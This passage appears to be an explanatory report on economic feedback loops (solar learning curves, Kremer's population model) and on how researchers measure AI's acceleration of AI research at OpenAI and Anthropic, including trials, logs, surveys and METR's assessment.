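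Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents instead. In 45 years of records on American firms, they find that patents per unit of research input have been rising, while firms' average growth has declined after controlling for growth in their patents. Patents differ enormously in value, so this doesn't prove that good ideas are as easy to find as before. But it does matter for what large numbers of artificial researchers could achieve, as the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. More researchers are the remedy if the main constraint is falling gains per researcher, but they will help less if the constraint is in turning ideas into growth.

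### Learning curves and the price of solar panels

The loop in solar power runs through factories and customers. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell as a manufacturer built more of them. Wright's law, in its general form, is:

cost of the *x*th unit = cost of the first unit × *x*^(−*b*)

Every doubling of total past production lowers the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). For solar panels, estimates since the 1970s usually come out near 20 per cent, which makes *b* about 0.32. At that rate, if a panel costs 100 dollars when the industry has made one gigawatt in total, it will cost 80 dollars at two gigawatts, 64 at four and about 11 at 1,024. Lower prices attract more buyers, whose orders bring the next doubling sooner.

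Each doubling of total production also takes as many panels as the industry has already made, so yearly sales have to double too if the doubling time is to stay constant. Since doubling total production lowers the price by 20 per cent, the loop can sustain steady exponential growth by itself only if a 20 per cent price cut doubles yearly sales. Growth slows if buyers respond less strongly than that and speeds up if they respond more strongly.

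Installed solar capacity has doubled roughly every two to three years for decades, which is fast but not clearly accelerating. Part of the demand also came from outside the feedback loop. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity, which made panels worth buying long before they could compete without help. This growth can't continue forever, because the market will eventually fill up and the materials in a panel will always cost something.

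It is also hard to know how much of the price fall came from production. Suppose factories learn nothing from making panels, but university research lowers the price by 10.6 per cent every year. Buyers respond to the lower prices, and total production doubles every two years. The price then falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, so the data fit a 20 per cent learning rate exactly. But a government that paid for twice as many panels would not make them any cheaper.

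When production grows this smoothly over time, a curve based on total output fits as well as one based on the date. Researchers can separate the two only where output changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Wartime orders are one possibility, because governments bought aircraft and tanks for military reasons, not because they had become cheap. But war also changes wages, materials and research, so the comparison never fully isolates the effect of output.

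### The longest loop: people and ideas

Human population growth did accelerate, and for much longer than chips or solar panels have existed. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains this with a model that combines two assumptions.

The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, and everyone can use it at once. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage for everyone. The growth rate of technology is then *g* × population, where *g* is the research productivity of one person.

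The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population rises until food runs short. Better technology feeds more people at the same standard of living, so population grows in proportion to technology. Putting the two together gives:

growth rate of population = constant × population

When population doubles, so does its growth rate, so on paper population would become infinite at a definite date. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population data and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking.

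To test the model, Kremer compared population estimates from one million BC to 1990 with the population growth that followed each. In his basic regression, each additional billion people is associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The last column below applies that estimate to some of his dates.

| Date | World population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate (%) | Yearly growth on Kremer's fitted line (%) |
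|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The line fits well from 1500 to 1900 but poorly for 1000 BC, when the estimates imply growth about five times as fast as predicted. Kremer found some signs of a break around 200 BC and suggests that earlier populations could still grow by settling new land. He also lists periods when growth stopped or reversed, such as the Mongol invasions and the Black Death.

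Kremer also found support in regions that lost contact with each other. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people means more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and bone needles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that five regions would rank in order of size by chance once in 120 times. But larger regions also have more kinds of climate, plants and animals, so population isn't the only possible explanation.

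### Why population growth stopped accelerating

The simple model assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but people can raise only so many children. As inventions came faster, population could no longer keep up, so technology began to make people richer as well as more numerous. Rising income meant more surviving children when people were poor, but at high incomes parents tended to have fewer children, for reasons that include longer education and the higher value of women's time. Kremer's fuller model predicts that population growth falls once income passes a certain level.

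The world passed that point in the 1960s. On Kremer's fitted line, the 1990 population of 5.3 billion should have grown by 2.8 per cent a year, and faster after that. It actually grew by about 1.3 per cent a year, reaching eight billion in 2022. Inventions continued, but people stopped using the extra wealth to have more children. That was enough to end the acceleration, without a famine or a shortage of ideas.

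### How far to trust the ancient numbers

Kremer took most of his population figures for years before 1920 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer relied on three estimates by Edward Deevey. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) points out that Deevey cited no sources for these estimates and never published them in a peer-reviewed journal.

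Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. A random underestimate of a population makes its later growth look too high, so small populations seem to grow faster than they did, which works against his theory. This defence covers only random errors, but McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of how developed a region's economy was, and errors in those inferences could create or hide a pattern.

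Arithmetic shows that population growth must have accelerated at some point. If the four million people whom Kremer's table gives for 10,000 BC had grown by just 0.1 per cent a year, they would have numbered almost 90 billion by AD 1. Average growth over that period must have been far lower, and by 1960 the rate was 2 per cent a year. It is much less certain that growth was exactly proportional to population. With such poor data, a smooth acceleration is hard to tell apart from a few sudden jumps, for example after the invention of farming and during the Industrial Revolution.

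### What is different if AI does the research

Falling research productivity alone can't explain why population growth accelerated and chip progress didn't. Kremer also considers a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so percentage gains get harder to achieve. Doubling the population then raises its growth rate by about 60 per cent instead of 100, but growth still accelerates. The inventions feed more people, some of whom become inventors. Better chips gave engineers better tools and paid for larger research budgets, but they couldn't produce engineers.

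People who expect AI to depart from the history of chips argue that an AI system that can do a researcher's whole job is both a product of research and a new researcher. Raising and educating a person takes more than twenty years, whereas a company can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop through AI's own capabilities adds to the one that existed in older industries, and whether growth accelerates depends on their combined strength.

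This is a good reason not to treat Moore's law as a forecast for AI, but it applies fully only to systems that replace researchers. Software took over most of the drawing, wiring and checking in chip design, and the industry still needed many more people for the work that remained. The same could happen with AI that writes code and runs experiments but leaves people to choose the problems and judge the results. Even if AI replaced researchers entirely, the feedback could still weaken for another reason, such as a shortage of chips, just as population growth slowed when richer parents had fewer children.

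## Measuring how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers

Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research, because the same researchers can't do the same work both with and without AI. Every estimate therefore relies on a substitute for that comparison, and some substitutes are much better than others.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
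| Randomised trials | Working time on similar tasks with and without AI | The effect on whole projects, and on work that people refuse to do without AI |
| Logged task outcomes | How often AI finishes the tasks that staff give it | How much time this saves, and how much the tasks matter |
| Staff surveys | How much people think they gain | Whether they are right |
| Shares and amounts of code | Who writes the code, and how much of it | Whether more code leads to more research |

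The order reflects how well each kind of evidence separates the effect of AI from other changes. But trials take months, so the most rigorous results tend to be about outdated models. The newest figures come mostly from logs and surveys at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell the tools being measured.

### Developer trials

The best-known trial is METR's from 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. This should spread easy and hard tasks about evenly across the two groups, so a clear difference in working time is probably due to AI.

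The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Before the trial they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their relative speed by about half.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, since many developers no longer want to work without AI. In its follow-up study, some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

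This distorts the result. For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length, where AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the rest. The trial should find that AI saves a quarter of her time if she submits all ten, but no saving if she keeps back the five that AI would speed up.

Many developers also simultaneously run several agents, AI systems that can write code, run it and react to the results over many steps. A developer who uses three agents to finish three tasks in two hours may record two hours for each task, for a total of six. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data imply, but this doesn't establish how much larger.

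METR has looked for alternatives that don't require anyone to give up AI. One study in METR's *Notes* uses 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. Adding up the time a person would have needed to do all the agent's work tends to exaggerate the gain, because people would have skipped some of that work without AI.

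### Logged outcomes at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed logs of AI researchers delegating their work to agents. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks research staff gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

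A follow-up from November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models.

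TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists rates for broader categories between August and October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The length of a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty, because easy work such as watching a training run can take a person hours.

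OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If researchers raise the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 per cent, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, in which case the success rate would understate the agents' improvement. Testing each new model on the same set of tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the work they are given.

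Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much time researchers save, because they have to explain each task and check the result. The table below uses OpenAI's success rates and two assumptions: explaining and checking together take half an hour for a three-hour task and one hour for a six-hour task, and a failed attempt is useless, so the researcher has to do the whole task afterwards.

| Time without AI | Agent's success rate | Average time with the agent | Speed compared with working alone |
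|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 23% (March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 3 hours | 46% (October) | 2.1 hours | 1.42 times |
| 6 hours | 13% (March) | 6.2 hours | 0.96 times |
| 6 hours | 35% (October) | 4.9 hours | 1.22 times |

Under these assumptions, researchers who delegated six-hour tasks in March would have lost time. The developers in METR's 2025 trial could have lost time in the same way, even if the AI often gave them what they wanted. The real gain may be larger than the table shows, since a failed attempt can still produce useful code and the researcher can do something else while the agent works. It may also be smaller, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar.

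The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same logs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR measures human working time by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, which must be precise enough to mark automatically.

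Naam's comparison doesn't rule out a sizeable uplift, because an agent can save time even with a success rate well below 80 per cent. A 35 per cent success rate was enough in the example above.

OpenAI's September report also contains evidence that doesn't depend on anyone judging success. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of its main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents solve problems researchers used to take to colleagues, though it doesn't show how much sooner the research gets done.

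### Running time is not research output

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains this as 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. The total includes agents that run in parallel and those launched by other agents. If a researcher runs four agents on the same bug and keeps the best fix, the total running time is four times that of one agent, but only one bug is fixed.

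By October the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) says these are calendar days, including weekends. For someone who works five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per working day, so comparing 5.7 directly with 3.1 understates the growth. This is growth in use, as is the growth in spending. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agent use would have cost 2,400 dollars a day in October, up from 1,500 dollars in September.

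News reports sometimes present such figures as productivity gains. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes "output for the typical research employee rising 124-fold since December". The sentence is about the growing use of agents, so the number presumably counts text the agents generated. If a researcher's own output had grown 124-fold, they would do in one day what used to take about half a working year.

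The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, while researchers' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was also growing. But OpenAI notes that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips could run more experiments even without better agents.

### Who supplied the ideas

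An agent that runs experiments saves a researcher time, but the research still depends on which experiments the researcher chooses. OpenAI therefore asked its staff where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff credited people with every idea they named, while AI helped implement those ideas.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the answers differed between teams. Infobae reports that researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour afterwards, and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

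These accounts come from memory and cover only the ideas researchers considered important. It can also be hard to tell who first had an idea in a conversation. Still, the accounts fit OpenAI's usage data for January to August, in which high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

Anthropic tested research judgment more directly for *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The company picked out 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model from November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best from April 2026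 won 64 per cent.

Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Neither figure measures how Claude compares with human researchers overall, because the moments weren't chosen at random. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because the moments stayed the same while the models changed.

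### What staff surveys can show

Survey estimates of the uplift vary widely depending on the question. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents would do at least as much as 100 without, an uplift of about 1.7 times. But the trade was hypothetical, so respondents never had to work with the smaller team.

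OpenAI also asked researchers whether they preferred the newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer as an assistant plus a model from 2024. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 chose the newest model. The comparison closely resembles a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which rates a model "High" for self-improvement if it helps researchers about as much as such an engineer would. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model released outside the company to reach that threshold. The researchers' answers don't measure how strongly they preferred the newest model.

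The median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a much higher estimate. It was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as METR's developers did in 2025, the true figure would have been about 2.7 times, though there is no particular reason to expect the same factor.

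Informal polls have produced an estimated gain of roughly twelvefold, which METR treats as very weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had used that survey to support its case that its models posed very little risk of automating research, so METR's criticism is not limited to surveys that report large gains.

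METR (2026) cites another Anthropic survey, in which four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With so small a sample, one different answer would have moved the result by more than five percentage points.

People also tend to report how much faster they work when the survey is meant to measure how much more valuable their work has become. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build without AI, but it isn't very important to the project. When METR asked about value, participants reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

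A large speed-up can overstate the value of the work AI does. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it presumably valued them at less than four years of an engineer's time, even though they made those errors a thousand times rarer.

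### Why eight times more code is not eight times more research

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share doesn't show how much faster anyone works. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she still adds 100 lines but Claude writes 80 of them, Claude's share is 80 per cent and the total is unchanged. If she writes 100 lines herself and Claude adds another 400, the share is the same but the total has risen fivefold.

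Anthropic also found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and engineers may use it for work that matters less. More fundamentally, research requires ideas, experiments and decisions about the results, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more of these.

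Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold increase still implies a considerable uplift. Under standard economic assumptions, he writes, coding agents alone plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. One common assumption of this kind is that research has a constant elasticity with respect to code:

research uplift = (increase in code)^*e*

If *e* is 1, eight times as much code means eight times as much research. If *e* is one third, it means twice as much research, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If *e* is 0.1, it means only 1.23 times as much. The result therefore depends heavily on *e*, which nobody can determine from the code itself. A constant elasticity also implies that more code always helps, even if a shortage of chips is what limits research. METR itself says that the production of code is "difficult to map to productivity in R&D".

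Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures research more directly by tracking tasks instead of lines of code. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights each task by human working time and relies partly on Claude to rate how much of it Claude can do. Infobae reports that none of the measured tasks ran completely without people.

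The index grew at least 26-fold in six months, but uplift grew far less. Suppose that Claude cuts the human time for the tasks it leads by nine tenths and makes no difference to the others. Work that used to take people 100 hours would then take them 74 hours on the other tasks and 2.6 hours supervising Claude, an uplift of 1.31. The uplift would be higher if Claude also helped with tasks that people lead, as it surely does. If the fourfold gain that staff reported in March was right, nearly all of it must have come from such help, because Claude had led under 1 per cent of the work a month earlier.

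### Research that agents did themselves

Agents have made their largest gains on tasks that a computer can score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. It made one component of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, but this cut total training time by only 1 per cent. The component must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved.

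Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

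Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers had presumably removed most of the waste from Gemini's software long before AlphaEvolve worked on it. The Anthropic test is better for comparing models, since they all start from the same code. It shows a very large improvement in one skill within a year.

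In another Anthropic study, agents also designed every experiment themselves. They worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 per cent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about 18,000 dollars of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

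Most research has no such scale, so experts have to judge whether a result is worth anything. Suppose agents write all the code for two research papers and every program runs correctly, but experts reject both papers because the experiments don't answer the question. A company that counted only working code would still record two successes.

### From a faster task to a faster project

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described AI doing experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he says he wouldn't yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". How much this speeds up a whole project depends on how much of the work is coding.

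Suppose that a project takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them for coding, and that AI makes coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 4 hours and the rest still takes 60. The total is 64 hours, so the whole project becomes 100/64, or 1.56, times as fast. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

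| Speed-up of coding | Total hours | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 64 | 1.56 |
| 100 times | 60.4 | 1.66 |
| Coding takes no time | 60 | 1.67 |

The first tenfold speed-up in coding saves 36 hours, and the next saves less than four. After the first, coding makes up only about 6 per cent of the remaining work. OpenAI likewise predicts that, in its own research, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

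Faster coding can also create new work. If people need ten extra hours to review what the AI wrote, the project takes 74 hours and the speed-up drops from 1.56 to 1.35. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. It now also has an automated reviewer read proposed changes. The company's test on past changes found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

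But agents also help with work other than coding, and in OpenAI's logs their use is growing in every category of research work. If AI also made 20 hours of analysis three times as fast, the project would take about 51 hours, a speed-up of almost two times. To match the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff estimated for their own work, the 60 hours outside coding would have to shrink to 21.

The calculation also assumes that researchers carry out the same project as before. When code takes less effort to write, they may write more of it, for example to test ten versions of an idea in simulation before using scarce chips on one. The constant-elasticity formula allows for such substitution. With an elasticity of 0.4, ten times as much code gives an uplift of 2.5, compared with 1.56 if the project needs the same mix of work as before. Logs of individual tasks aren't enough to determine which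 assumption is closer to the truth. Measuring how fast the models improve, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic, doesn't require choosing between them.

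## Measuring whether AI models improve faster, and how much of that is due to AI

Testing whether AI makes models improve faster requires judging both whether they improve faster than they used to and whether that speed-up would have happened without AI.

Suppose a laboratory's best model used to gain 10 points a year on some index and gained 20 last year. The scores show that the rate doubled. But if the laboratory also hired many more researchers, it might have gained 16 points without AI tools, and AI would account for only 4 of the 10 extra points. Nobody can observe that year without AI, so estimates of AI's contribution are always much less certain than measurements of the rate. A common mistake is to present evidence of a faster rate as evidence that AI caused it.

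### Choosing the index, the break date and the models

Whether AI models seem to be improving faster depends on the scale used. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon has gone with a rise of about five ECI points. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. A chart of the horizon in hours would then curve steeply upwards, while a chart of the ECI for the same models would be a straight line. As with computer chips, progress has sped up only if the doubling time has got shorter, which would show as a steeper ECI line.

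The result also depends on the break date, which separates "before" from "after". Suppose an index is 100 in January 2024, then 104, 112, 116, 124 and 136 at six-month intervals.

| Break date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 8 | 16 | 2.0 times |
| January 2025 | 12 | 16 | 1.3 times |
| July 2025 | 10.7 | 20 | 1.9 times |
| January 2026 | 12 | 24 | 2.0 times |

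A researcher who tries every break date and reports the largest ratio will often find an acceleration even in scores that only fluctuate around a straight line. Choosing the date for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the month most staff began using coding agents, is safer. Very recent breaks are also weaker evidence because the "after" rate depends on only a few models.

Finally, one company's models can start improving faster even if the industry's best score keeps rising at the same rate. If that best score rises by 14 points a year and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up in one year, the company's score rises by 24 points, 1.7 times as much. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up in this way.

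### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them internal data on each stage of training, the compute it used, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and its forecasts for a future model. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they interviewed roughly 15 employees and did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

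The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler statement that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

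Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects their doubts about the method. The confidence interval covers only chance variation, assuming the index, break date and choice of models are right. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.

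The drop to 1.4 is what one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up, but 1.4 may be too low. Other laboratories presumably didn't give METR scores for their unreleased models, so the comparison would mix Anthropic's newest models with older ones from its competitors.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may instead have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates have recently risen further, and because AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

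METR also saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

### What unreleased models add

Outsiders can test only the models that a company releases, and Anthropic's released models suggest a different pattern. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found that they rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only one point above it.

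A single jump like this doesn't show that the rate has changed. A company that trains one unusually large model can get ahead of its trend once and then continue at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that one can argue the public models show a step at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the internal models rule this explanation out.

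The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these internal models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

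Adding unreleased models makes the data more current, but it can distort the trend unless every model is dated by the same event. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each scoring seven points higher than the last, and releases each one three months after finishing it. Its models improve by 14 points a year. If a researcher dates the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the last two appear only three months apart, and the rate seems to jump to 28 points a year. Dating every model by the end of training avoids this error.

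### How much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation, since models usually improve when trained with more compute. Training compute could still have grown, as long as its growth did not speed up.

For the next step, METR relied partly on interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff, including the informal polls with the twelvefold estimate. These indicated that AI help could account for a doubling of the pace, though METR found them hard to interpret. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, but METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

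METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It believes that other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. The public can't follow the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, because METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause are redacted (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

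This percentage is easy to misread because it is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the total pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's 80 per cent of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The table shows the same calculation for METR's plausible range and for a lower share of 50 per cent.

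| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Effect of AI if its share is 80% | Effect of AI if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

AI by itself doubles the pace only when the highest rate is combined with the higher share. METR's central estimates therefore support the claim that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, but not the claim that AI alone has doubled its pace.

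### The dispute over experimental compute

Ruling out training compute leaves the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

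software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes research labour four times as effective and R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples R&D compute, progress becomes four times as fast, and the extra compute accounts for nearly half of the proportional gain. After allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50 per cent of the acceleration. He says this result doesn't depend on the exact equation.

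Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, one could credit AI with both the ideas and the chips, since Anthropic would have had neither without it. But as Tadepalli concludes, limits on chips could remove much of the gain, which matters a great deal to a government that wants to slow the process down. He also argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of how many chips its researchers received.

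Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam notes that their analysis does not show how much of the gain came from AI.

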